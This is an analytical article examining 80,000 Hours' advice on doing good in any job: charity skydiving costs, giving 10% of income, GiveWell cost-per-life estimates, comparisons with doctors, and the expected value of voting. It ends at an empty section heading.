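# 80,000 Hours on Having a Positive Impact in Any Job

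## What the chapter advises and how it has changed

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches careers and advises people who want to do good with theirs. It began in Oxford in 2011 and is named after the approximate number of hours in a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Its free online career guide has twelve parts. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, wrote the original with the organisation's staff and has since revised it. According to its introduction, *Why should I read this guide?*, the guide is mainly for English-speaking students and recent graduates in their twenties who are secure enough to make helping the world an important goal. The organisation adds that it is rarely more than about 70% confident in its answers.

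Most of the guide is about which job to take, but Part 3 is for people who will keep the job they have or choose one for other reasons. In its current text, 80,000 Hours' *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact* argues that anyone can greatly improve other people's lives without changing jobs or making a major sacrifice, if they choose carefully how to do it. The claim applies most strongly to people on an average graduate salary in a rich country. The chapter describes three routes: giving 10% of income to very effective charities, political advocacy (with voting as the worked example), and being a "multiplier", someone who enables or persuades others to do more good.

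80,000 Hours has ties to some of the organisations it recommends. Will MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also co-founded Giving What We Can, which runs the 10% pledge. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, grew out of GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose work the chapter uses to estimate the cost of saving a life. 80,000 Hours discloses the funding link in a note.

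### Social impact, expected value and counterfactual impact

The chapter's arguments rest on three ideas, which the first book version of the guide explains more fully than the current text. In *80,000 Hours*, Todd defines social impact as how many people's lives an action improves and by how much. Teaching ten adults to read therefore has more social impact than teaching one, and perhaps more than buying a hundred people lunch. The definition covers quality of life as well as lives saved, and it includes people who benefit only decades later. Environmental damage counts indirectly, through the harm it does to people and other animals.

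An action's effects are uncertain, so Todd compares actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of helping 100 people is then worth about as much as certainly helping 90. The rule is easy to accept in this example but harder to accept for voting, where the argument depends on a very small chance of a very large effect.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. For example, an extra doctor in a country with plenty of doctors improves health by less than the total benefit of the treatments they give, because other doctors would have carried out the most valuable procedures anyway. Todd applies the same reasoning to David Nalin's work. In 1968, Nalin found that patients with diarrhoea could be rehydrated with water containing the right amounts of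 salt and sugar. Researchers credit the treatment with saving about 50 million lives, or roughly a million a year since then. Someone else would have found it eventually, but if Nalin brought it into use only six months sooner, his contribution was still about 500,000 lives.

### The parachuting audit

80,000 Hours opens the chapter with sponsored skydiving, as a warning that a good cause and a willing volunteer are not enough. *Parachuting for charity* (Lee, Williams and Hadden, 1999) analysed every parachute injury from two centres in Tayside, Scotland, over five years. Of the 174 patients, 163 (94%) were first-time jumpers raising money for charity. About 100 of those 163 were admitted to hospital, for nine days on average. About 1,500 people made charity jumps at the two centres between 1991 and 1995 and raised more than £120,000. After paying for the jumps, £45,000 was left for the charities,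 or £30 per jumper.

The audit's headline figure is that the National Health Service (NHS) spent £13.75 of public money for every pound that reached a charity. With an injury rate of 11% and an average cost of £3,751 per casualty, each charity jumper cost the NHS about £413 on average and raised £30. The 163 casualties cost about £610,000 in total, nearly all of it for hospital admissions, which cost £5,781 each.

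80,000 Hours suspects that the audit undercounted donations, but says that even five times the recorded amount would be less than the health costs. This is only just true if the recorded amount means the £120,000 collected, since five times that is £600,000, but it is true by a wide margin if it means the £45,000 that charities received.

The other caveat, that skydiving is a lot safer today, weakens the example much more. British Skydiving's *How Safe?*, a 2023 guide from the sport's governing body, puts the injury rate at about one in 1,400 for tandem jumps, in which an instructor is strapped to the novice. For novices jumping alone with a line that opens the parachute automatically, the rate is about one in 250. British clubs no longer train novices on the old round parachutes. Charities also receive more per jumper. The Fire Fighters Charity asked tandem jumpers at Strathallan in Scotland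 to raise at least £395 and expected to receive £140 on average, according to its *Skydive Enquiry Pack* (2019). The table below combines these rates with the 1990s cost per casualty.

| | Charity jumpers, Tayside, 1991–95 | Tandem jump, recent rate | Solo static-line jump, recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 1,000 jumps | 110 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Health cost per jumper, at £3,751 per casualty | £413 | £2.70 | £15 |
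| Money reaching charity per jumper | £30 | £140 | £140 |
| Health cost per pound reaching charity | £13.75 | 2p | 11p |

If treating a casualty now costs three times as much, the last two figures rise to about 6p and 32p. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues counted patients, whereas British Skydiving counts any injury a skydiver reports, even a scratch. British Skydiving also warns that the tandem rate may look unusually good because fewer older and unfit people applied to jump during the Covid pandemic. But these differences are small compared with a gap of more than a hundredfold, so a charity jump today very probably raises more than it costs the health service. The share lost to the jump itself has hardly changed. About 35% of the minimum tandem sponsorship reaches the charity, compared with 37% of the money collected in Tayside, although every pound raised above the minimum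 now goes to the charity.

The audit is good evidence about two centres in the early 1990s. In *Parachuting*, Baiju and James (2003) also found that the cost of treating injured jumpers was substantial compared with the money some of the jumps raised. In that study, 23 of 32 injured jumpers were on their first jump, and civilians had received 6.5 hours of training, compared with 31.5 for military personnel. Neither study shows how often charity events in general do more harm than good.

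The audit also differs from the chapter in its measure, because Lee and colleagues compared sums of money while the chapter is concerned with effects on lives. Much of the rest of the chapter argues that the same sum can do far more good in one place than in another, so £45,000 for an exceptional charity could in principle outweigh £610,000 of hospital care. The comparison works for Tayside because many of the charities also worked on health, and there is no particular reason to think they were exceptional.

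### Volunteering and personal consumption

The chapter objects to volunteering because volunteers need supervision, and untrained people who use up trained managers' time can easily take more from an organisation than they contribute. 80,000 Hours thinks a big reason volunteering schemes survive is that volunteers are more likely to donate. It gives the example of FORGE, a refugee organisation whose donations fell sharply after it cut its volunteering scheme to be more effective.

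FORGE is a single case, but its fall in donations fits the idea that volunteering keeps donors attached to an organisation. The fall also means the scheme was worth more than the volunteers' labour. If the lost donations exceeded the cost of supervising the volunteers, the example counts against cutting the scheme.

The best evidence in favour of volunteering comes from 80,000 Hours' own earlier writing. *5 ways to make a big difference in any career*, an early note, included "high impact volunteering" among the five. In it, 80,000 Hours conceded that charities often see volunteers mainly as a source of funds, but held that some volunteers have a large impact, especially when they use their skills on effective causes. Giving What We Can's volunteer-run local groups, for example, had raised tens of thousands of pounds. Even the current chapter invites readers to help a political campaign for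 free, run a local effective altruism group, or take administrative work off a busy scientist's hands. So the objection to volunteering is best read as applying to unskilled work that uses up scarce staff time, and would-be volunteers can ask the organisation they want to help whether it would rather have the money.

80,000 Hours dismisses changes to personal consumption more briefly. It calls them the most common advice, with cycling to work, ethical products and a smaller carbon footprint as examples, and says that many of these changes "achieve very little". It gives no figure for this, but there is a reasonable argument behind it. A person can cut at most their own share of emissions, whereas a donation or a change in policy can affect far more than that.

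However, other people may copy what they see. The 80,000 Hours note mentioned "some evidence" that publicly changing one's behaviour can lead others in a social network to make similar changes, citing a summary in Nick Cooney's 2010 book *Change of Heart*. This is second-hand support for an effect of unknown size, but the current chapter relies on something similar when it recommends leading by example as a way to spread ideas. Changing one's behaviour also doesn't compete much with giving, since a person who cycles to work may well have more money left to give. The chapter's ranking of the two holds for someone with limited money and attention, but it is a weak reason to stop making personal changes.

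### From early note to book chapter

The advice began as reassurance. In the early note, the 80,000 Hours team worried that constantly searching for the very best opportunities could demoralise its members, and that some had lost sight of how much good they could do in any career. Besides skilled volunteering, the team recommended donating, fundraising, advocating for neglected causes, and building career capital, meaning skills, experience and connections that might help later. Another early 80,000 Hours article, *How to make a difference in any career*, also listed five ways to do good. It was for people who were not free to choose a career because they had invested too much in their present path, were happy where they were, or had other constraints.

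In the self-published book, the advice became a passage in chapter 2, which asked whether one person can make a difference. *80,000 Hours*, Publishers Weekly's review of the latest edition, dates the self-published book to 2016, while the organisation dates it to 2017. The chapter already opened with the parachuting story, then compared careers, from ordinary doctors through Nalin to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Todd then gave everyone else a two-step recipe, which was to take the job they found most fulfilling and give away 10% of their income. A separate heading suggested advocacy for readers who did not want to give money, and helping others was for those with neither money nor influence. The current chapter keeps that order. By the time of the self-published book, career capital had moved to its own chapter, and an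 appendix covered improving one's position in any job.

The passage became a separate web page, *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact* (Todd, 2017), which is dated as first published on 6 April 2017. The material was still in chapter 2 of the book in the February 2023 file (80,000 Hours, 2023).

In 2019, 80,000 Hours prioritised a more serious series on its "key ideas" over the guide. It expected to lose some readers but to reach more of those likely to change careers. Time spent on the site fell further than expected, and user surveys suggested that people who had changed careers were more likely to have used the old guide. 80,000 Hours therefore relaunched the guide in 2023, with the any-job advice as Part 3, and said that it was primarily for people aged 18 to 24.

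The latest rewrite accompanies a book that Penguin Random House published in May 2026. 80,000 Hours announced the book that March as a full revision by Todd, with new chapters on artificial intelligence. Chapter 3 is titled "Can You Change the World Without Changing Jobs?"

The 2023 edition of 80,000 Hours' *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact* addressed its promise to "any college graduate in a rich country". The new edition extends it to anyone, with graduates as the strongest case. The section on advocacy, previously addressed to citizens of rich countries, is now for citizens of countries that have large economies or populations and are at least partly democratic. The new edition also adds a paragraph on personal consumption and a doubt about the parachuting donations, and it moves the admission that skydiving has become safer from a note into the main text.

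80,000 Hours has softened its criticism of volunteering. In 2023 it wrote that donations were "the main reason" many volunteering schemes persist and that volunteering was often not effective. The current text calls donations "a big reason" and says only that effectiveness is "not always guaranteed". It also drops a link to advice on volunteering well, along with two examples of helping others. One was a story, probably fictional, about a NASA janitor who told President Kennedy he was helping to put a man on the moon. The other was a co-founder of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio whose management work frees the scientist Kevin Esvelt to do more research. The current text replaces them with an unnamed famous scientist who gains an hour of research for every hour that someone else spends on the scientist's admin, lab preparation or childcare.

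## Giving 10% of income

The first of the chapter's three routes is to take whichever job you find most rewarding and give away a tenth of what it pays. The argument rests on three premises: a dollar is worth far more to a very poor person than to a graduate in a rich country, the best health charities do even more good with it than a cash gift does, and the donor hardly misses the money.

### What a dollar is worth to someone much poorer

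80,000 Hours starts with GiveDirectly, a charity that has sent cash by mobile phone to very poor people in East Africa since 2008. The effect of these transfers is easy to estimate, though 80,000 Hours does not think they are the best use of a donation. In surveys around the world, people rate their life satisfaction about half a point higher on a scale of 1 to 10 for each doubling of income, whether they are poor or rich.

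If wellbeing is logarithmic in income, then W = a × ln(y), where W is wellbeing, y is income and a is a constant. An extra dollar then adds a/y, so it adds less the more someone already has. The average US graduate earns $77,000 a year, or $54,500 after tax, while GiveDirectly's recipients in Kenya live on about $800. Since $54,500/$800 is 68, a dollar does about 68 times as much good for the recipient as for the graduate. A tenth of the graduate's after-tax income would double the yearly income of about seven people.

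The $800 is the wrong figure for this purpose, and it makes the argument look weaker than it is. It is adjusted to show what a recipient's consumption would cost at American prices. At the exchange rate, the same consumption comes to $286 a year, according to the chapter's note. The adjusted figure is right for comparing living standards, but the recipient spends the donated dollar at Kenyan prices too. A dollar added to $286 raises income by 1/286, and under a logarithmic relationship only the percentage increase matters. The multiple is then $54,500/$286, or about 190. 80,000 Hours doesn't give this figure, which is recalculated from the chapter's inputs. Updating the $286 from 2018 for inflation, as 80,000 Hours does with the adjusted figure, lowers the multiple to about 160.

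Two corrections lower the multiple. In a worked example for Rwanda, GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) puts transfers at 85% of the programme's total cost. The formula also applies to a single extra dollar, whereas GiveDirectly sends a household about $1,000. If a transfer doubles someone's income for a year, the average dollar adds only about 70% as much wellbeing as the first. With both corrections the multiple is a little over 90, so 68 is still on the cautious side for a graduate with no dependants. The multiple would be several times lower for a graduate whose salary supports a family, because the Kenyan figure is consumption per person.

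The logarithmic relationship between income and wellbeing is less certain. As 80,000 Hours says in a note, the survey data show only a correlation, and people in richer countries differ in much besides income. But the conclusion holds even if the relationship isn't exactly logarithmic. If wellbeing rose with the square root of income, extra money would lose its value much more slowly, and a dollar would still do about 20 times as much good in Kenya. 80,000 Hours would be surprised if its $800 figure were wrong by more than a factor of five, and an error that large would reduce the multiple from 68 to 14.

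### What happened when GiveDirectly sent the money

Randomised trials provide better evidence than surveys do that cash improves recipients' lives. The largest trial in the chapter's notes covered 653 villages in western Kenya, where GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in three payments over eight months. The researchers chose at random which villages received the money. They chose one-third of the villages in some areas and two-thirds in others, which let them measure effects on neighbours.

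*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found large gains for recipients and for households that received no cash. It estimated that each dollar sent raised local economic activity by about $2.50. About 18 months after the programme began, recipients were spending 13% more on consumption and owned 26% more assets. Prices rose by only about 0.2%.

Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, later studied child deaths in the same trial, collecting records of more than 100,000 births. While the transfers were being paid, recipient households had 48% fewer deaths before age one, or about 19 fewer per thousand births. More mothers gave birth in hospital, and women worked about half as many hours in late pregnancy and the first months after birth. The effect on deaths faded quickly when the money arrived more than three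 months from the birth. The researchers had named infant and child mortality as their main outcomes in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely.

Because of this trial, GiveWell now estimates that GiveDirectly's main programme is three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought, even after halving the mortality result and heavily discounting the gains to neighbours. It still does not plan to fund the programme. In *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), GiveWell judged that the programmes it does fund are at least twice as good. Its full analysis puts cash at 30–40% of the value of its marginal grants, which makes those grants roughly two and a half to three times as good as cash. The chapter's notes still put the figure at about ten times.

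The size of the gap depends on a value judgement as well as evidence, because GiveWell has to weigh higher consumption against lives saved. It bases the weights partly on surveys in Kenya and Ghana, and accepts that people could reasonably choose different ones. Someone who puts more weight on raising incomes could prefer GiveDirectly without disputing the data.

### The cost of saving a life

For the second premise, 80,000 Hours says that GiveWell's top charities can save a life for about $3,000 on average. Its source, GiveWell (2024), works through one grant to Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive medicine in the months when malaria is most common. A month's course costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses, enough to protect 498 children for a season. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among these children and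 the older children around them, including 2.9 in the high season. The medicine prevents 46% of the high-season deaths, or 1.3 deaths. GiveWell reduces this to 1.0 because some other funders will move their money elsewhere in response.

This calculation explains why a $7 treatment does not save a life for $7, but it covers a single grant in Nigeria. GiveWell warns that this grant may be better than its typical grant and that costs will probably rise. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (updated September 2025) gives average costs per life saved for 2022–2024 of $3,500 for Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for Malaria Consortium, $4,500 for New Incentives' payments for infant vaccination and $5,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation's nets. Location matters as much as the choice of charity. GiveWell (2021), a methods page last updated in November 2025, reports two Malaria Consortium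 grants from the same month, at about $3,500 per life in Nigeria and $6,500 in Togo.

The table shows what 10% of a $77,000 salary buys at different prices. The last column shows that amount divided by three, the number of lives 80,000 Hours credits a doctor with saving over a career.

| Cost per life | Lives per year on $7,700 | Lives over 40 years | Multiple of a doctor's three lives |
|---|---|---|---|
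| $3,000 | 2.6 | 103 | 34 |
| $4,000 | 1.9 | 77 | 26 |
| $5,000 | 1.5 | 62 | 21 |
| $5,500 | 1.4 | 56 | 19 |

80,000 Hours rounds down to two lives a year, which leads to its figures of "over 80 lives" and "over 20 times" a doctor's impact. It calculates the 10% from salary before tax, although it used after-tax income for the cash comparison. Using after-tax income here too would lower every figure in the last three columns by 29%.

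The calculations also assume that the cost of saving a life stays the same for 40 years. GiveWell funds the best opportunities first, so saving each additional life costs more as funding grows. GiveWell reports that it raised $616 million in its 2025 financial year, 49% more than the year before, and that it expects to make about $1 billion of grants in 2026. A new donor may well pay more per life than past averages suggest. Part of a gift to one charity may also end up funding another, because GiveWell can respond by giving less to the first charity and more to others.

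### The comparison with a doctor

The estimate that a doctor saves about three lives over a career comes from Greg Lewis, a former doctor who worked it out with 80,000 Hours. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, Lewis first divides medicine's total contribution to health in the UK among the country's doctors, which gives about 70 lives per career. But the UK already has about 300 doctors per 100,000 people, and across countries, ill health hardly falls as the number of doctors rises beyond that level. Using a curve fitted to the cross-country data, Lewis estimates that one more doctor saves five years of healthy life a year. Over 40 years that is 200 healthy years, or about seven lives at 30 healthy years per life. Countries with more doctors also tend to be richer and better educated, and controlling for such differences halves the estimate to 100 healthy years,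 or about three lives.

After those controls, the link between doctors and health was no longer statistically significant, so the data alone do not rule out zero effect. Lewis expects the true figure to be lower than three lives. Nurses and other staff deserve some of the credit, and most people who enter medical school take a place that another good applicant would have filled. Allowing for both, Lewis's best guess is one or two lives. 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, Part 2 of the current guide, describes the 100 healthy years as already accounting for these two factors, but Lewis adjusts for them after reaching that figure.

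Part 2 adds that the true figure is unlikely to be more than ten times higher, which would be 30 lives. Donating a tenth of after-tax income over a full career still saves more, about 40 lives at $5,500 per life.

Doctors can donate too, so none of this is a reason to avoid medicine. Lewis gave about £10,000 in the first year of practice, half of it to global health charities, and estimated that this half saved 1.6 lives, compared with about 0.1 from clinical work. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* estimates that a whole UK medical career does about as much good as a $20,000 donation, less than three years of giving for the average graduate.

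### How the figures have changed

The chapter's numbers have changed a good deal since 80,000 Hours' self-published book, where the argument appeared in a chapter also called *Can one person make a difference?*. The 2023 figures come from 80,000 Hours' *No matter your job, here's 3 evidence-based ways*.

| Edition | Recipient's income | Value of a dollar, compared with the donor | Cost per life | Doctor's lives | Claimed advantage over a doctor |
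|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 book | $200 | 340 times | $3,000 | 4 | Matches a career in two years (about 20 times) |
| Intermediate web edition | $500 | 108 times | $4,000 | 5 | 8 times |
| 2023 figures | $800 | 68 times | $5,000 | 3 | About 10 times |
| September 2026 | $800 | 68 times | $3,000 | 3 | Over 20 times |

The Kenyan income figure rises fourfold between the first row and the last, which overstates how much richer Kenyans became. The book's $200 appears not to be adjusted for prices, and the book compared it with a graduate's income before tax. Later editions adjusted the recipient's income for prices and subtracted tax from the donor's. Subtracting tax improved the comparison, but adjusting for prices made the multiple too low.

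The claimed advantage over a doctor doubled after 2023 because 80,000 Hours lowered its figure for the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to $3,000. Rounding exaggerated the change, because the unrounded number of lives saved per year rose from 1.5 to 2.6 while the chapter's figure went from one to two. GiveWell's current averages range from $3,500 to $5,500 per life. At those costs, the advantage would be roughly 19 to 29 times if the 10% is taken from salary before tax, or roughly 13 to 21 times if it is taken after tax.

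In every edition, a dollar given as cash does dozens of times more good for the recipient than for the donor, and a graduate who keeps giving saves several times as many lives as a typical doctor in a rich country. These conclusions are more reliable than any particular multiple.

### Critics of aid

80,000 Hours points out that even strong critics of aid have said little against programmes like these. The economist William Easterly attacks large, top-down aid schemes in *The White Man's Burden*, but ends by calling for vaccines, antibiotics and other "obvious goods" to reach the poorest people. Dambisa Moyo, who argues in *Dead Aid* that most aid does harm, exempts emergency and charity-based aid. Easterly's passage supports the chapter's choice of programmes. Moyo's exemption is weaker support, because leaving charities out of an argument against aid to governments doesn't imply that charities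 work.

Other critics do object to the kind of giving the chapter recommends. In *The Great Escape* (2013), the economist Angus Deaton argues that governments become accountable by taxing citizens and providing services in return, and that large flows of outside money weaken this accountability. GiveWell's estimates allow for governments and other funders moving money elsewhere, but not for a loss of accountability, which would be very hard to measure. The best reply is that the malaria grant in GiveWell's example, at $6.4 million, was too small to free a government from needing its taxpayers. But the objection gets stronger as giving grows. 80,000 Hours calculates that the richest tenth of the world could give $5 trillion a year, and concedes in a note that corrupt leaders might try to extract such money from their citizens.

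The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, reviewing MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in 2015, complained that effective altruism leaves the institutions that produce poverty untouched. The chapter answers that anyone who thinks systemic change does more good can fund that instead. This is a fair defence of giving 10%, since the pledge lets donors choose where to give. But the figure of 80 lives applies only to the health charities, so a donor to political reform, pandemic prevention or AI safety needs a separate argument that the money will do good.

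In *Wired* in 2024, another philosopher, Leif Wenar, argued that advocates of aid count the lives it saves and neglect the people it harms. The Kenyan trial partly answers this objection for cash, because researchers checked whether higher prices harmed neighbours and found very little harm. For the health charities, GiveWell acknowledges possible downsides that its simple cost-per-life calculation leaves out. These would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of a child's survival, but "$3,000 per life" is an estimate of the main benefit and does not subtract every side effect.

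### What it costs the giver

The relationship behind the 68-fold multiple implies that losing 10% of income lowers life satisfaction by about 0.08 points on the ten-point scale. Doubling the incomes of seven recipients adds about 3.5 points in total for a year. The third premise therefore largely follows from the first and has the same weakness, because both rely on correlational data.

80,000 Hours also says that extra income does little for happiness above a certain level. It put that level at $40,000 in the book and $55,000 in the 2023 figures, and now puts it at $75,000. That is close to the average graduate's salary, so many younger graduates will earn less. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness levelled off at about $75,000, although their overall rating of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth later found no levelling off. In 2023 Killingsworth,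 Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data together and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. The chapter's argument doesn't depend on a threshold, because if happiness rises with the logarithm of income, giving away 10% lowers it only slightly.

The stronger claim is that giving makes people happier. Earlier editions cited a study which found that, in 122 of 136 countries, people who had donated in the past month were more satisfied with their lives. The difference was as large as that associated with doubling income. 80,000 Hours noted that happier people probably give more, and the current text omits the study. If giving caused only about 15% of the difference, that would make up for the 10% of income given away. But the survey recorded only whether people had donated, not how much, so it cannot show that giving 10% is better for the donor than giving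 1%.

In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton tested whether spending money on others makes people happier. They gave 46 people $5 or $20 and randomly assigned them to spend it that day on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on others were happier that evening. This suggests that generosity can lift a person's mood for a day, but giving away a small windfall is very different from giving away a tenth of a salary for 40 years. The evidence better supports the claim that giving 10% is a small sacrifice than the claim that it leaves the giver better off overall.

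### The pledge and earning to give

Giving What We Can's pledge is a public but not legally binding promise to give 10% of income. Students commit to only 1% until they graduate, and anyone unsure can take a trial pledge of 1% or more for a period they choose. 80,000 Hours advises caution for people who have significant debt or financial problems, doubt they can keep the promise, or plan to take a lower-paid job. The edition with 2023 figures also advised caution for people who expected to have their impact mainly through their work.

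The 40-year totals depend on how many people keep the pledge, and 80,000 Hours gives no figure for this. It reports more than 10,000 members who have pledged over $1 billion. The 2023 figures were 9,000 members and $3 billion, so the total fell by two-thirds while membership grew. Both totals are money promised rather than donated. The comparison with a doctor depends less on people keeping the pledge, because at $5,000 per life an average graduate's donations would save three lives in the first two years.

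Earning to give involves donating a much larger share of income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines it as taking a better-paid job than you otherwise would, one that is harmless or useful in itself, and typically donating 20–50% of the salary. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, and Julia Wise gave about $2 million over 13 years, half of it to GiveWell's recommendations. At $5,000 per life saved, that half would save about 200 people. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics, and the couple now expect to do most of their good through that work.

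80,000 Hours does not think earning to give is usually the best option, and it advises against harmful jobs even when the donations seem to outweigh the damage. It once promoted Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to give the profits away. He was later convicted of fraud after billions of dollars of customers' money went missing. 80,000 Hours thinks the temptation to act unethically to protect a fortune is mainly a danger for people trying to become extremely rich, and not a big concern in ordinary jobs such as accounting or engineering. The danger is even smaller for someone who gives 10% from a job they already have, because the pledge gives them no reason to change jobs for the money.

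## Political advocacy and helping others do more

For readers who would rather not give money, 80,000 Hours suggests political influence, and its main example is an hour spent voting. 80,000 Hours supposes that one candidate for US president wants to spend an extra 0.2% of GDP on foreign aid. With GDP at $23.3 trillion, that is about $47 billion a year, or $187 billion over a four-year term. A vote in a contested state has between a one in 10 million and a one in a million chance of deciding the election, so the expected extra aid per vote is:

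- $187 billion × 1/10,000,000 = $18,700
- $187 billion × 1/1,000,000 = $187,000

The current chapter prints only the higher result. The 2017 book used the lower probability, and that switch alone multiplies the answer by ten.

### The chance of deciding an election

A vote decides a US presidential election only if the voter's state ties and the winner needs that state's electoral votes. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated both probabilities a week before the 2008 election, using state forecasts based on the latest polls, and multiplied them. The chance of casting a deciding vote was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. In safe states it is effectively zero. According to 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting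 important?*, Gelman's modelling puts the chance for a Californian at about 1 in 100 trillion, though that number is too small to take literally.

Estimates from 2024 support the top of the range. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Eric Neyman first estimated the chance of one vote deciding the election at 1 in 3 million in Pennsylvania and 1 in 6 million in a typical swing state. A week before election day, with the race still close, Neyman's estimate for Pennsylvania was about 1 in a million. A reader of the post got a similar answer by forecasting each candidate's votes in Pennsylvania, with a standard deviation of 80,000 to 90,000. This forecast implied a 1 in 306,000 chance of a tie. Multiplying by a 35% chance that a tied Pennsylvania would decide the election gave 1 in 874,000.

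The table applies these probabilities to the chapter's $187 billion.

| Voter | Chance of deciding the election | Expected extra aid |
|---|---|---|
| California, safe state | 1 in 100 trillion | Less than a cent |
| Average US voter, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | $3,100 |
| Four most pivotal states, 2008 | 1 in 10 million | $18,700 |
| Typical swing state, 2024 | 1 in 6 million | $31,000 |
| Pennsylvania, 2024, early estimate | 1 in 3 million | $62,000 |
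| Pennsylvania, 2024, a week before the vote | 1 in 1 million | $187,000 |

So the $187,000 figure applies to the most pivotal state just before a very tight election. In mid-October 2020, only four states gave a voter a better than 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 80% of eligible Americans live in states that cannot change the result.

80,000 Hours argues that each extra vote makes a candidate slightly more likely to win outright, or to win the dispute if the result is contested. This is its reply to people who object that courts or recounts would settle any election close enough for one vote to matter. The reply is right as long as nobody knows the margin in advance.

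The chapter also says that a vote's expected influence is about the same in smaller rich countries, because each vote is more likely to change the result. This holds if the chance of a tie rises in proportion as the electorate shrinks. But the organisation's full analysis uses a square-root rule, under which an Australian, in an electorate a tenth the size, is only about three times as likely to decide the result. Since the budget is also about a tenth the size, an Australian vote would then influence roughly a third as much money in expectation.

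### Brennan's calculation and Barnett's reply

In his 2011 book *The Ethics of Voting*, the philosopher Jason Brennan estimated that a vote is worth practically nothing. He imagined an election with 122,293,322 voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate, whose victory is worth $33 billion to the public. One vote is then worth $4.77 × 10<sup>−2650</sup>.

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, traces this result to the model, which treats votes as independent tosses of a coin with a known bias. Across 122 million tosses, the candidate's share hardly varies, so under the model it is almost certain to fall between 50.4% and 50.6%. Real forecasts are far less accurate. If the bias is exactly 50% instead, a vote is worth over $1 million under the same model.

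Barnett's alternative needs much weaker assumptions. Suppose there are a million other voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Barnett assumes that when favourites lose, they finish within ten points at least half the time. In recent US Senate races, they did so 92% of the time. The favourite then has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible vote counts, and an exact tie should be at least as likely as any of the others because it is closest to the forecast. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5%/50,000, or one in a million.

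More generally, the chance of breaking a tie is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of citizens. If electing the better candidate is worth *b* to the average citizen, the total benefit is *b* × *N*. A vote that breaks a tie raises the candidate's chance of winning from one half to 1, so it gains only half of that benefit on average. The expected benefit of voting is therefore at least ½ × *b* × *N* × 1/*N* = *b*/2, and voting is worthwhile if *b* is more than twice the cost of voting. The chapter's estimate must also be halved when the probability refers to an exact tie, as in Gelman and colleagues' work, but not when it comes from Neyman's figures, which already measure the rise in a candidate's chance of winning.

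Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, question whether a tie is at least as likely as a clearer defeat. Polls might either be accurate, in which case the favourite gets 52%, or miss a whole group of voters, in which case the favourite gets 48%. A tie could then be less likely than either result. Liron and Enoch cite 2016, when some polls included too few white voters without college degrees.

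This objection correctly shows that Barnett's conclusion isn't guaranteed, but it makes little difference unless forecasts are quite precise. If the uncertainty around both 52% and 48% is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the two curves merge and the dip at 50% disappears. Brennan also accepted Barnett's main point in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), agreeing that the coin-toss model makes the probability too low, but added that a vote that can do great good can also do equally great harm.

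### Choosing the better candidate

The possibility that a vote does harm affects the chapter's estimate more than the dispute about probability does. If a voter has probability *p* of choosing the better candidate, the expected value of the vote is multiplied by 2*p* − 1. 80,000 Hours notes that a vote has half its full value if the voter is 75% likely to be right. At 55% it has a tenth of that value, and at 50% it has none.

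In *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), Brennan argues that most voters should put their chance of picking the better side near 50%, because they know little and their party loyalties usually come from historical accident rather than evidence. Brennan also asks why, if voting Democrat is like donating $5,000, voting Republican isn't like stealing it. On this view, telling everyone to vote achieves little, because good and bad votes cancel out. Barnett sets this problem aside by assuming a well-informed voter.

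Richard Chappell, another philosopher, replies in *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020) that voters don't need a precise estimate. They need only a justified belief that one candidate is better and that the race is close, because unknown effects are as likely to count for that candidate as against. A reader objected that victories can provoke a backlash, so electing a good president might make a bad successor more likely. Chappell found this more troubling than Brennan's argument, but doubted that backlashes are usually as large as the original gains, since many reforms last.

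Chappell's reply shows that an informed vote can have positive expected value, but not that the value is close to $187,000. For the value to be that high, the voter needs to pick the better candidate much more often than chance. 80,000 Hours thinks a little research gives a big advantage over the average voter, and cites a 2014 survey in which only 38% of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives. But knowing who controls the House is much easier than predicting which candidate will do more good, and committed supporters on both sides feel sure of their judgement. Agreement from well-informed people who usually disagree with the voter would be better evidence that the voter is right than the voter's own confidence.

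### What the extra spending achieves

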